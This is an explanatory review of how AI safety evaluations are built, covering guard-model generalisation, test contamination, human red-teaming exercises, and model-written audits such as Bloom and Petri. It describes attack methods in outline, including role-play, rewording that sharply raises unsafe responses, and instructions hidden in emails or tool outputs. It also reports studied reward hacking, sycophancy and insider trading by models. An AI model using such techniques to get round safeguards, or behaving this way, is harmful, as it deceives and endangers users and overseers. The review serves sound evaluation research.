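Safety classifiers, or guard models, decide whether a prompt is harmful before a chatbot answers it. Developers often train and test them on the same mixture of public datasets. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) combined 18 datasets totaling 105,000 prompts and trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal activations. Fomin compared how the classifiers did when the combined prompts were split randomly into training and test sets with how they did on each dataset after training only on the other 17.

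The measure was AUC, the probability that a classifier rates a random harmful prompt as more suspicious than a random harmless one. For one language model, AUC was 0.996 with random splits and 0.912 with whole datasets held out, so the classifier misordered 8.8% of such pairs instead of 0.4%. Across four language models, the gap in AUC ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

Fomin also trained a classifier to name the dataset a prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time. Eleven of the datasets each contained only harmful or only harmless prompts, so a classifier could label those prompts correctly just by recognising their source. The gap was 12.5 points on five datasets that contained both kinds, so this doesn't fully explain it. Several standard methods for making classifiers less dependent on the source of the prompts failed to close the gap.

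These datasets differ in much more than their writers. Some contain plain requests, and others hide instructions in emails or in the output of software tools. Fomin's gap therefore reflects new formats and forms of attack as well as new writers.

Other evidence suggests that a new topic or style from a familiar source is less of a problem. In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026), researchers removed four risk topics from the training data of the WildGuardMix dataset and tested their classifier on those topics. The only notable drop was on copyright violations, where accuracy fell to 62.2%. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026), classifiers trained on WildGuardMix lost two to three points on 412 prompts selected from a related dataset for their unusual style. Two guard models that, according to the paper, had not trained on WildGuardMix lost 2.7 and 1.6 points,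 so a familiar style gave little advantage there.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 newly written ones. Qwen3Guard-8B, the best model on the public prompts, fell from 91.0% accuracy on those to 33.8% on the new ones. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B fell only from 56.2% to 49.7%.

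Part of the reported gap comes from the mix of harmful and harmless prompts. The public set had 500 harmless prompts, compared with ten in the new set, so a guard model that lets nearly everything through will score better on the public set regardless of who wrote the prompts. The study's totals allow an estimate of accuracy on the harmful prompts alone.

| Guard model | All prompts, public | All prompts, new | Harmful only, public | Harmful only, new |
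|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

Llama Guard's 26-point drop almost disappears, and Granite Guardian shows no clear drop either. But Qwen3Guard and WildGuard miss far more of the new harmful prompts, and both fall behind Granite Guardian. A model-by-writer interaction would produce this kind of change in ranking.

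It is less clear that unfamiliarity caused the change. Young notes that the study's author wrote the new prompts, which may favour styles of attack expected to succeed. Many of the new prompts presented a harmful request as ordinary research or business, whereas the public benchmark prompts tend to ask openly. Training Qwen3Guard on a few of the new prompts and testing it on the rest, as Geva and colleagues did with BERT, would help show whether the style was new to the model or the prompts were just harder.

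Results on harmless prompts may also depend on who wrote them. *Membrane* (2026), which introduces a defence for AI agents, measured false refusals first on harmless prompts written by its own authors and then on two sets written by other people. The systems ranked differently on the outside sets, partly because those prompts involved no attack techniques. Results also varied between the two outside sets, with WildGuard refusing few of the harmless prompts in XSTest but roughly three quarters of those in OR-Bench-Hard.

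### Published prompts and their rewordings

Once a test is public, its items can end up in training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways this happens. Developers may collect the test's files along with other web pages, or pick up blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the items. They may also train on similar questions, or include the test on purpose to raise a model's score.

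Safety researchers often reuse public prompts openly. *INSEP* (2026) trained a defence on prompts from AdvBench, HarmBench and a third public set, using paraphrases and translations to expand 1,627 prompts to 5,056, and tested it on different prompts. Training and test prompts can also overlap by accident. *PsychoSafe* (2026) found that 37 of the 440 base prompts in SORRY-Bench, which it used as a test, were also in its training data, because both drew on public safety datasets.

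A model that has only learned the published prompts should refuse them but give unsafe responses when they are reworded. *Intent Laundering* reports this pattern for ten models. Rewording raised their average rate of unsafe responses from about 4% to 88% on AdvBench and from about 11% to 79% on HarmBench. This doesn't prove that the models had memorised the prompts, because they could have learned to refuse alarming language in general, and a reworded request may also be harder to recognise as harmful. Zhou and colleagues, whose rewordings were mostly translations and mixtures of languages, found few reliable changes.

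Aithos reported the opposite pattern in its blog post *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data*. It took a scenario published in 2023 that tempts a model to trade on inside information, wrote 200 variants with the same meaning, and ran each version 100 times on several models. Llama 3.3 traded on the information in over 85% of runs with the published wording and almost never with much shorter versions. Qwen 3 did so in about 31% of runs with the published wording, at a similar rate with variants of about the same length, and rarely with much shorter or longer ones. Claude Sonnet 4 refused every time.

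Aithos suspects that seeing the prompt during training created these blind spots. But Claude 3 Haiku also did worse on the published wording and versions close to it, although its training data should predate the prompt. Researchers are more likely to publish a scenario that produces bad behaviour, so this wording may be unusually effective. Aithos suggests a similar explanation for the older models. Whatever the cause, a test with this one prompt would have made Qwen 3 look much less safe than a test with much longer or shorter versions.

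### How to build a held-out-writer split

The studies above suggest the following procedure for an organiser who can train a model on part of their item set.

1. Record a code for each item's writer, their team, the instructions they followed and any language model they used. Codes can stand in for names. SemEval's organisers declined to tell Arango and colleagues which tweets shared an author, partly for privacy reasons, which made a split by user impossible.
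2. Treat people who could have picked up each other's habits as one group. This includes members of a team and people who wrote in a shared document. Keep paraphrases and translations with the original item.
3. Limit how much any one person contributes. Arango and colleagues' cap of 250 posts per label is one example, but a smaller dataset needs a lower cap.
4. Assign whole groups to the test part until it reaches the intended size. Keep the proportions of topics and of harmful and harmless items the same in both parts.
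5. Make random splits with the same size and proportions, train the same model on both kinds of split and compare the scores.
6. Repeat this with different groups held out, and train the model several times on each split.
7. If the score is lower on new writers, move some of their items into training, as Geva and colleagues did, and test on the remainder.

To balance topics, the organiser needs to plan for each team to write about every topic. If one team wrote all the prompts about weapons, holding out that team also holds out the topic, and no later analysis can separate the effect of the team from the effect of the topic.

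Repeating the test with different writers held out matters because groups of writers differ so much. Suppose five teams wrote 400 prompts each, and holding out each team in turn lowers a classifier's accuracy by 3, 5, 8, 10 and 14 points. The average drop is 8 points, but holding out only one team could have given a result of 3 or 14. Training runs vary too, which is why Geva and colleagues repeated each of their experiments three to nine times.

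Many existing datasets don't record who wrote each item. Züfle, Dankers and Titov (2023), in *Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation*, offer a substitute for splitting by writer. They trained a model on hate-speech data, grouped posts with similar internal representations, and put whole groups into the test set. They kept the label proportions equal so that a different mix of labels couldn't explain a lower score, and averaged the results over several groupings and training runs. On Reddit posts, the stricter of their two methods lowered F1 scores for hateful posts from about 82 to mostly between 0 and 25. This approximates the worst case, so it shows that a model handles some kinds of posts badly but doesn't estimate how it would do with a typical new writer.

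### When the training data are unknown

An evaluator who tests someone else's chatbot can't choose what the chatbot was trained on, and usually can't find out. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) notes that the makers of two guard models, Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, have not disclosed the composition of their training data. Keeping test items secret, as MLCommons does with AILuminate's official prompts, makes it harder for a model to memorise them, but it doesn't prevent a developer from buying other prompts from the same suppliers.

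Evaluators can reduce the risk by commissioning items from people who have never written training data for the developers whose models are being tested. Suppliers would have to declare their other customers, and even then the new writers might share habits with the people who wrote the training data.

Another option is to compare published and newly written items on the same topics, using older models as a reference. Adversarial NLI used models that had not trained on the dataset to show that the reserved workers' items were no harder than the others. A chatbot whose training ended before a test came out can serve the same purpose. If it does equally well on the published and the new items, while later chatbots do better only on the published ones, familiarity with those items is a likely explanation. If the older chatbot shows the same gap as the later ones, as Claude 3 Haiku did to some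 extent in the Aithos study, the items themselves probably differ.

Developers are much better placed to run this test because they know which suppliers wrote their safety training data. They could leave out one supplier's prompts, train a small model on the rest and test it on the omitted prompts, then repeat this for each supplier. The model would still have learned from web text, which may include public safety prompts and write-ups of them, so the experiment would measure only what the model gains from the supplier's prompts in safety training.

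## Human red-teamers and the instructions they receive

Red-teamers adapt their attacks to each system, so the results depend on their skill, their persistence and what the organiser told them to look for.

### An exercise with 324 crowdworkers

An early large exercise shows how unevenly people contribute. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic paid 324 US crowdworkers to attack its language models, resulting in 38,961 attempts. In each attempt, a worker talked with a model, usually for one to four turns, and tried to make it say something harmful. At every turn the worker chose the more harmful of two possible responses, and at the end rated the attempt's success from 0 to 4.

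About 50 workers made roughly 80% of the attempts, or more than 600 each. The other 270 or so averaged fewer than 30. The exercise therefore drew on far fewer independent writers than its headcount suggests.

Some workers were also much better than others at drawing out harmful responses. Ganguli and colleagues used a separate model to score how harmful each response was, then estimated each worker's effectiveness from the most harmful response in each conversation. If Anthropic had happened to recruit more of the effective workers, its models would have looked less safe.

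Pay influenced the attacks too. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who made up 307 of the 324, earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for every five conversations, so they earned more by working faster. Some repeatedly used the same template to ask for an insult, changing only the details. Each variation counts as a separate attempt, even though a hundred of them reveal little more about a model than ten do.

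Even with so many attempts, the crowdworkers missed some kinds of attack. The researchers saw none that asked for harmful programs, although the models had been trained on some computer code. Anthropic's own staff found they could get harmful output by asking a model to play a malevolent character, but the crowdworkers' data contained no attacks of this type. Ganguli and colleagues said they could have mentioned code in the instructions, but had kept them open to encourage creativity.

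### Whether the uneven workforce distorted the comparisons

With a workforce like this, the comparisons between models could easily have been wrong. Ganguli and colleagues checked, and the main results held up.

The red-teamers tested models of three sizes and four types. The first type was a plain language model, and the second was the same model prompted with 14 example conversations to make it helpful, honest and harmless. The third used rejection sampling, generating 16 responses and showing red-teamers only the two least harmful. Anthropic trained the fourth with reinforcement learning to give helpful and harmless responses. The organisers assigned red-teamers to models at random and didn't tell them which model they were testing.

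To check the results, the researchers fitted a statistical model of roughly this form:

score = type and size of model + worker + harmfulness of the worker's plan + recruitment platform + chance

The worker term adjusts for each person's average effectiveness, so a model doesn't look worse just because better attackers tested it. The plan is a short description that workers wrote before each attempt.

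After these adjustments, rejection sampling still made models the hardest to attack, and among the models trained with reinforcement learning, larger ones were still harder to attack than smaller ones. The 14 example conversations still made little difference. These results deserve as much weight as the differences between workers. Workers can vary greatly in skill without changing which model looks safer, as long as the organiser spreads them fairly across the models.

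The paper's appendix gives the check's conclusion but not the coefficients, so readers can't see how much the estimates changed. The worker term is also the same for every model, so it corrects for writer severity but can't reveal a model-by-writer interaction, such as some workers being unusually good at attacking one type of model.

Anthropic trained its harmlessness scorer on the workers' choices between pairs of responses in attacks on the largest prompted model. It then used the scorer to build the rejection-sampling and reinforcement-learning models, which people from the same pool of workers attacked. Another possible problem is therefore that those models did well partly because they had learned from these particular attackers. A held-out-writer split could test this.

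One of the main results also depended on the choice of scorer. Larger reinforcement-learning models did better on the automatic harmlessness score, which Anthropic had trained them to maximise, but the workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size.

The type of test did change one conclusion. Anthropic's earlier work with a fixed set of prompts had found that the 14 example conversations made models less toxic, especially the largest ones. The examples had no discernible effect against human red-teamers. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that the fixed prompts may have been less adversarial. Switching from fixed prompts to live attackers affected this result more than adjusting for which crowdworkers attacked.

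### Disagreement about what counts as success

Someone also has to decide which attacks succeeded. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers read each of 1,000 conversations and rate them on the same scale as the attackers. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. For the attacker and the three reviewers together, kappa was 0.32, which is low. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers counted ratings of 3 and 4 as success and all others as failure. If raters would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.49 means two of them give the same verdict about 75% of the time.

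Leaving out the attackers' own ratings raised kappa further, to 0.55, so attackers saw their results somewhat differently from outsiders. They rated about 35% of their own attempts as successful. When the same person makes and judges an attack, a high success rate can mean that the person is a skilled attacker or a generous judge. An organiser can separate the two by having someone else rate every attempt.

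### Whether background changes what people find

Ganguli and colleagues could not study the effect of background, because they collected the data anonymously and had no way to link the demographic survey to the attacks. Three later studies are relevant, but only one had a comparison group.

In *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), 225 people red-teamed a proprietary model in 8,360 conversations. Some had to try to get the model to produce hate speech or stereotypes about a particular gender or ethnic group. Half of these attacks came from members of the targeted group and half from outsiders. The researchers also compared raters from inside and outside the group.

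| Measure | Members of the group | Outsiders | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that broke the assigned rule | 26% | 29% | 0.30 |
| Attacks that broke any rule | 41% | 35% | 0.10 |
| Conversations that raters said broke the hate-speech rule | 50% | 41% | below 0.01 |
| Conversations that raters said broke the stereotype rule | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if there were no real difference. Members and outsiders attacked about equally well, but members were more likely to judge a response to be hate speech. For both rules together, members saw a violation in 45% of conversations. The figure for outsiders is 39% in the paper's results table but 30% in its text. The table's figure is much closer to the 41% that outsiders recorded for each rule.

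These results don't rule out a modest effect of background on attack success, since the six-point gap for breaking any rule could be real. All the red-teamers worked from detailed instructions that named the rule and the group to target, and background might matter more when people choose their own targets. Two groups with the same success rate may also find different problems. In Rastogi and colleagues' study of image generators, for instance, people from different regions often wrote about different things, although they had also prepared differently.

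In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at how red-teamers draw on personal experience in their attacks. They recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, who are stereotyped as less able than people from universities in the capital. Each participant spent up to 45 minutes trying to make a chatbot express the stereotype. Together, the participants made 82 attempts and rated 52 successful, 14 ambiguous and 16 unsuccessful.

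Many participants drew on discrimination they had experienced, seen or feared. One who had worked as a private tutor built a scenario around the attitudes of parents who hire tutors. Participants thought outsiders could not have asked such searching questions. They may be right, but the study included no outsiders for comparison.

The researchers also gave the participants a card with six suggested strategies, and most kept it open while they worked. Role-play, one of the six, appeared in 37 of the 82 attempts. The attacks therefore reflect the card as well as the participants' lives, much as crowdworkers' questions followed the sample questions in Parmar and colleagues' study.

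This kind of work can be painful, and participants' distress rose sharply during the session. Kim and colleagues had already turned away seven applicants whose answers suggested a risk of renewed trauma. The precaution was sensible, but it may have excluded some of the people a stereotype has hurt most.

Professional training might also matter. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who create or reuse red-teaming datasets. Twenty saw red-teaming as a search through an enormous space of possible prompts and cared about success rates, coverage and variety. The other two saw it as detecting unacceptable content, which they measured against agreed labels.

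Alvarado Garcia and colleagues link the search view to training in reinforcement learning and the detection view to training in language processing. The link looks loose, because 14 of the 22 interviewees described themselves as specialists in language models or language processing. All 22 had a background in computer science, so the study can't show whether people such as doctors or social workers would have approached the task differently. Nineteen concentrated on single messages and only three on longer conversations, which suggests a shared blind spot.

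### What organisers ask for

Organisers give red-teamers very different tasks. Of the 228 exercises and methods that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, 38 relied on people and the other 190 were automated. The human exercises lasted from 30 minutes to two weeks and paid from $38 for a short session to $2,000 for an expert. One exercise limited each message to 30 words. Instructions for people usually state a goal and often add rules about what not to do. Instructions for models tend to assign a role, such as expert red-teamer, and often tell the model to ignore ethical limits.

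Exercises with different instructions also tend to produce different material. Weidinger and colleagues compared conversations from their own exercise, Anthropic's 2022 exercise and a public contest at the 2023 DEF CON hacker convention. They added real conversations in which users had flagged a problem, then sorted up to 4,000 conversations from each source into 20 themes. The table shows five of the themes, with percentages calculated from the published counts.

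| Theme | Anthropic, 2022 | DEF CON, 2023 | STAR, 2024 | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with malicious acts | 21% | 1% | 1% | under 1% |
| Gender and racial bias | 4% | 1% | 25% | 2% |
| Personal and financial data | 3% | 13% | under 1% | 1% |
| Advice and recommendations | 1% | under 1% | 1% | 30% |
| Images and software | under 1% | under 1% | 0% | 13% |

The STAR conversations cluster in the areas the instructions specified. Anthropic and the DEF CON organisers gave red-teamers more freedom, but this didn't broaden coverage. Red-teamers in each exercise focused on a few themes, which differed between exercises. In all three, they neglected the problems that users flagged most often, though those in the STAR exercise couldn't upload files.

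The comparison can't show how much of this is due to the instructions, because the exercises also differed in their people, models and dates. The sorting also used the models' responses, so some of the differences may come from how the models wrote.

### Changing only the instructions

To isolate the effect of instructions, Feffer and colleagues simulated red-teaming with 45 versions of five real sets of instructions. The originals came from Anthropic's exercise, the South Korean study, Meta, the security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (physical harm, psychological harm and harm to autonomy) at three levels of specificity.

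The same language model then wrote 100 attacks from each version, and an automated procedure refined them against five target models. This produced 22,500 attempts, of which 20,812 gave usable results. Another model rated each response from 1 to 10, and a rating of 6 or more counted as a success.

| Feature of the instructions | Success rates | Ratio of highest to lowest odds |
|---|---|---|
| How specifically they named the harm | Broad 18.3%, intermediate 16.1%, specific 17.3% | 1.17 |
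| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% | 1.36 |
| Examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% | 1.65 |
| Definitions of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% | 1.29 |

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 20% success rate means odds of 0.25. The ratios in the table are calculated from the success rates and don't adjust for the other features.

Using the same scale, Feffer and colleagues found that a typical difference between target models (one standard deviation) multiplied the odds of success by 1.31, and a typical difference between kinds of harm multiplied them by 1.24. Average success rates ranged from about 11% against GLM-5.2 to 20% against Mistral-7B-v0.1. That gap of about nine points isn't much larger than the seven-point gap between instructions with and without examples.

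But those five targets were all open-weight models with fairly similar resistance to these attacks. When the researchers added a proprietary frontier model, which was far more resistant, the typical difference between targets rose from a factor of 1.31 to about 5.7. The features of the instructions still had effects in the same directions, but these were no longer comparable in size to the effect of the choice of model. Instructions could plausibly change which of two similarly resistant models scores better, but they are unlikely to reverse a large difference.

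The evidence is stronger for specificity than for examples and definitions, because the researchers set the level of specificity themselves, whereas examples and definitions came with the original instructions. Only the Anthropic and UK instructions contained examples, and only the Meta and UK ones defined harm, so anything else that sets those instructions apart could explain the results. When the researchers used a stronger attacking model, the effects of examples and definitions were statistically significant on the main test only when the analysis ignored other differences between the five original sets of instructions.

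Specificity had little effect on average, but it could change how two targets compared. The table shows the success rates of physical-harm attacks on GLM-5.2 and Mistral-Small.

| Harm named in the instructions | GLM-5.2 | Mistral-Small |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm in general | 13.9% | 11.5% |
| Loss of life | 5.1% | 15.0% |
| A specific means of causing death | 5.3% | 15.7% |

With the broadest instructions, Mistral-Small looked slightly safer than GLM-5.2, although the gap was within the margin of error. With the most specific instructions, attacks on GLM-5.2 succeeded a third as often as attacks on Mistral-Small. Feffer and colleagues suggest that naming a severe harm triggered GLM-5.2's refusals, while vaguer requests got past them. An organiser who used only broad instructions would have missed GLM-5.2's advantage. This resembles a model-by-writer interaction, except that the instructions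 changed rather than the writer.

Language models can react strongly to small changes in a prompt, whereas a person might skim the instructions or ignore them and rely on personal experience. Feffer and colleagues themselves say that simulations cannot replace research with human participants. Instructions do influence people, as Parmar and colleagues found when they gave graduate students sample questions, but no one has yet repeated the 45-version experiment with human red-teamers.

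### When attack success rates can be compared

Feffer and colleagues argue that an attack success rate means little unless the organiser discloses the instructions the red-teamers received. If publishing the exact wording would be dangerous, they recommend describing its main features, such as its length and whether it included examples. This is good advice for comparing separate exercises. Within a single exercise, a comparison of systems can be fair even if the instructions stay private, but it may hold only for those instructions.

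Success rates are comparable only if each attempt gave the attacker about the same number of chances. In a four-turn conversation, Anthropic's workers saw eight responses, any of which could be harmful. Conversations in the STAR exercise averaged 16 turns. Anthropic's 35% and STAR's 26–29% therefore don't show that the STAR model was safer, especially since Anthropic's figure relies on the attackers' own judgments of success.

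The systems should also face equally capable attackers. Ideally, every red-teamer attacks every system without knowing which one it is. If that would take too long, the organiser can assign people to systems at random and limit each person's attempts. The order of the systems should vary from person to person, because people improve with practice. Participants in the South Korean study struggled at first and became noticeably better after their first success, so a system that everyone attacked last would look less safe than it is.

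Instructions, time limits and pay should be the same for all systems. Weidinger and colleagues built their instructions from a template, filling in a rule to break, a level of aggressiveness and a type of use at random. They suggest that exercises with similar templates would be easier to compare, but acknowledge that experts may find it harder to use their knowledge when instructions are so detailed. An organiser could give every red-teamer some tasks with broad instructions and some with specific ones, and report the results separately. That would reveal cases like GLM-5.2, where specificity makes a large difference.

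The same scorer should judge all the attempts, without knowing which system produced each response. If people do the judging, each system's responses need the same mix of raters, since members of a targeted group may see more violations than other raters.

Reusing attacks can also bias a comparison between systems. If red-teamers develop their attacks on system A and the organiser then tries the successful ones on system B, A will tend to look worse because the attacks were chosen for working on A. It is fairer to give red-teamers equal time to adapt to each system, or to write all the prompts before anyone tests either system.

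Finally, the organiser should report results for each red-teamer as well as the total. Suppose ten people attack both A and B, and attacks on A succeed more often overall. If nine of the ten succeeded more often against A, a different group of similar people would probably rank the systems the same way. If only five did, the overall ranking may depend on one or two unusually effective attackers.

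## Language models as item writers

Human red-teaming is expensive and hard to scale, so evaluators increasingly have language models write the test items. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer and colleagues, 2022), an influential early example, produced 154 datasets this way. Crowdworkers agreed with 90–100% of the items' labels. This suggests that most individual items were sound, but it doesn't show whether another writer would have produced similar ones.

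Items can also be less reliable on harder material. In *SILENCER*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models write maths questions with answers, and a stronger model judged about 12% of the answers wrong.

### From a description to a test

Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, present a tool that automates most of the work. A researcher describes a behaviour, such as going along with a user's delusions, and can add example conversations. A language model then does the following:

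1. It expands the description into a fuller account of the behaviour and how it might appear.
2. It writes scenarios, each with a situation, a simulated user and background instructions for the target model.
3. It plays the user, and any software tools, in a conversation with the target.
4. It scores the conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appeared.

The main result is the share of conversations that score 7 or more. Researchers are meant to read some samples and adjust the settings before a full run. They can also filter out unrealistic conversations and those in which the target noticed it was being tested. In one experiment this filtering slightly raised the rate of bad behaviour, so the score depends partly on the choice of filter.

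Bloom can use different models for different steps, but Claude Opus 4.1 did every step in the published results for 16 models, several of which were also Claude models. The number of scenarios can be misleading, because one setting produces 50 scenarios by writing ten and making four variations of each.

*ASSERT* (Fogliato, Palia and colleagues, 2026) describes a process with more human control. GPT-5.5 drafted a definition and scoring rules for a test of deception in conversation, and the researchers edited them by hand. They combined six deceptive behaviours with four situations, such as a user who starts from a false premise. Grok 4.3 then wrote five scenarios for each of the 24 combinations. The researchers thus fixed the balance of topics in advance and left the details to the model.

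Petri is more exploratory. Anthropic launched it in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. A person supplies a short instruction, and a model called the auditor improvises a scenario around it. The auditor can rewind the conversation and try something else, so the models being tested receive different messages, as they do with human red-teamers. The current version, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, comes with more than 170 of these instructions.

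Some benchmarks mix items from different sources. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), for example, tested 24 models on scenarios from Bloom, Petri and human writers. Breaking down such a benchmark's scores by source would be an easy way to look for differences between writers.

### Changing the model that writes

Gupta and colleagues gave four models the same definition of political bias and asked for 100 questions to test it. All four covered a similar range of topics, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4 wrote mostly opinion questions, while GPT-5 and Kimi K2 wrote mostly policy questions. Grok 4 wrote the most questions with a Democratic slant, Kimi K2 wrote more with a conservative slant, and nearly all of GPT-5's were neutral. None of the models wrote many questions about culture, the third type the researchers looked for. Combining questions from all four would have balanced the slants but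 still left few questions about culture.

This experiment compared the questions but not the scores they produced. In another, the researchers tested whether Bloom could detect quirks they had given to a Claude model. They kept Opus 4.1's scenarios and changed only the model that played the user. One quirk was growing steadily more cheerful. The model with this quirk scored about 6 points higher than the normal model with most of the simulated users, but only 1 point higher when GPT-5 played the user.

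Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, ran Petri with two auditors on coding tasks. They tested for reward hacking (here meaning using unintended workarounds on impossible tasks) and sycophancy (supporting a bad code change under pressure from the user). Three models from other developers scored the conversations. The table shows average scores from 1 to 10 (higher is worse), with 20 conversations for each combination.

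| Behaviour | Auditor | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.68 | 1.70 |
| Reward hacking | Grok 4.5 | 3.85 | 4.78 |
| Sycophancy | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.70 | 3.35 |
| Sycophancy | Grok 4.5 | 7.40 | 2.35 |

Both targets scored more than twice as high on reward hacking when Grok was the auditor, which is mostly a difference in writer severity. DeepSeek looked worse than Grok on sycophancy with either auditor, but the gap was 2.35 points with one and 5.05 with the other.

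The material given to the auditor mattered at least as much. When GPT-5.6 also received the abstract of a reward-hacking benchmark and transcripts of Grok taking it, Grok's score rose from 1.70 to 6.12. The abstract alone produced most of the increase. The effect disappeared when the researchers used a different description of reward hacking. They recommend trying several auditors in a pilot before relying on Petri's results.

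A model's own safeguards can also limit what it writes. When Slater and colleagues tested whether the targets would follow harmful instructions, many of their requests to GPT-5.6 were refused as a possible cybersecurity risk, so they had to leave it out of that analysis. An organiser who relied on one cautious model could end up with few items on the most dangerous subjects.

In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) estimated how much the auditor affects scores when the scenarios stay the same. They used eight Norwegian scenarios and different sizes of one model, Qwen3.5, as target, auditor and judge. The target explained 52% of the variance in scores, the auditor 28% and the judge 25%. Each share is calculated after setting aside the variance that the other two factors explain, so the shares don't add up to 100%.

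Judges disagreed mainly about the overall level of the scores, which matters little when comparing two targets. But the choice of auditor affected the comparison. With the much stronger GPT-5 as auditor, all the safety-trained models scored so low that the differences between them nearly vanished, which means that a good attacker can be a poor choice for ranking models.

### Models that rank themselves first

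A model that writes a test may also have an advantage when it takes the test. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, measured this self-bias in translation, using Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. Each model wrote 200 texts per language direction, all three translated them, and the model that had written the texts scored the translations. The researchers converted the scores to ranks, with 1 the best, and defined self-bias as follows:

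self-bias = (average rank a model gives itself) − (average rank the other models give it)

A negative number means a model ranks itself better than the others rank it. The table shows average ranks for translation into English from Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo.

| Translator | Ranked by Gemini | Ranked by GPT | Ranked by Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
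| Claude | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

Each model ranked itself first. Both of the others ranked Claude last, giving it an average rank of 1.67. Its self-bias is therefore 1.12 − 1.67 = −0.55.

Xu and colleagues ran two further tests to separate the effects of writing and scoring. In one, the models wrote the texts and MetricX, a separate program for rating translations, scored the translations. In the other, people wrote the texts and the models scored the translations.

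| Role of the model | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes only | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Scores only | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
| Writes and scores | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

Writing alone gave each model some advantage, though Claude's was small, and scoring alone gave a larger one. Xu and colleagues conclude that the two effects compound, because self-bias was greater when a model did both jobs than when it only wrote. But Gemini and GPT showed the most self-bias when they only scored. Only Claude's results clearly suggest that the effects add up, though the comparison isn't exact because the scoring-only test used different texts.

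One source of the writing advantage is that models avoid material that is difficult for them. When Gemini had to supply a translation along with each Bemba text, it wrote texts that were much easier to translate, with an average MetricX error score of 2.73, compared with 8.49 when it wrote only the texts. Self-bias persisted when the models wrote texts without translations, so this avoidance explains only part of the advantage.

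### Similarity within and between models

Xu and colleagues suspected that each model also had a recognisable style that it handled better than its rivals did. To measure this, they used chrF, which scores how much two texts overlap in short sequences of characters. They scored each text by model A against every text by model B and averaged the K highest scores, with K = 5. The mean of these averages over all of A's texts is chrF@K(A, B). To measure how similar a model's own texts are, they compared each one with the model's other texts.

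In Bemba, GPT's texts scored 37.8 for similarity to its own other texts and about 32 for similarity to Gemini's and Claude's. Gemini's and Claude's texts were also most similar to their own model's other texts, by roughly 2 to 4 points, even though the instructions varied the topic, length and style. Some of the similarity came from texts that got stuck repeating the same words, which happened in 22% of Gemini's texts across Bemba and Aymara, 6% of GPT's and none of Claude's. Gemini was slightly better than the other models at translating its own broken texts into normal English.

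The researchers then selected three sets of 50 from each model's 200 texts: the 50 most similar to the model's other texts, the 50 least similar, and 50 chosen at random. The table shows the resulting self-bias for Bemba and Aymara.

| Role of the model | Texts selected | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes only | Most similar | −0.240 | −0.296 | −0.205 |
| Writes only | Random | −0.207 | −0.240 | −0.053 |
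| Writes only | Least similar | −0.170 | −0.195 | 0.045 |
| Writes and scores | Random | −0.342 | −0.256 | −0.616 |
| Writes and scores | Least similar | −0.250 | −0.265 | −0.600 |

Filtering items for variety, rather than sampling them at random, reduced the writing advantage only modestly for Gemini and GPT, but removed Claude's, which was already small. When the models also did the scoring, filtering helped Gemini but made almost no difference to the other two. Using an independent scorer would probably help more than selecting items better.

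These results come mainly from languages in which the models write poorly. When the models wrote in English for translation into Bemba or Aymara, self-bias stayed within 0.15 of zero. Xu and colleagues also had the models write and score general chatbot questions, and report self-bias near zero in English and Korean. That is true of Gemini and Claude, but GPT's self-bias was −0.205 in English, close to its −0.218 in Bemba. Self-bias in English may therefore depend on the model. Self-bias matters most when comparing models with similar scores, since all three models ranked three weaker models in the same order.

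### Wrong answers and pooled tests

To measure self-bias, Yuan and colleagues divide a model's accuracy on a test by the average accuracy of a group of reference models, which adjusts for the test's difficulty. Self-bias is this ratio on a test the model wrote minus the ratio on a test people wrote, so a positive number means the model has an advantage on its own test. For example, a model might score 80% on a human-written test, where the reference models also average 80%, and 77% on its own test, where they average 70%. The ratios would be 1.0 and 1.1, so its self-bias would be 0.1.

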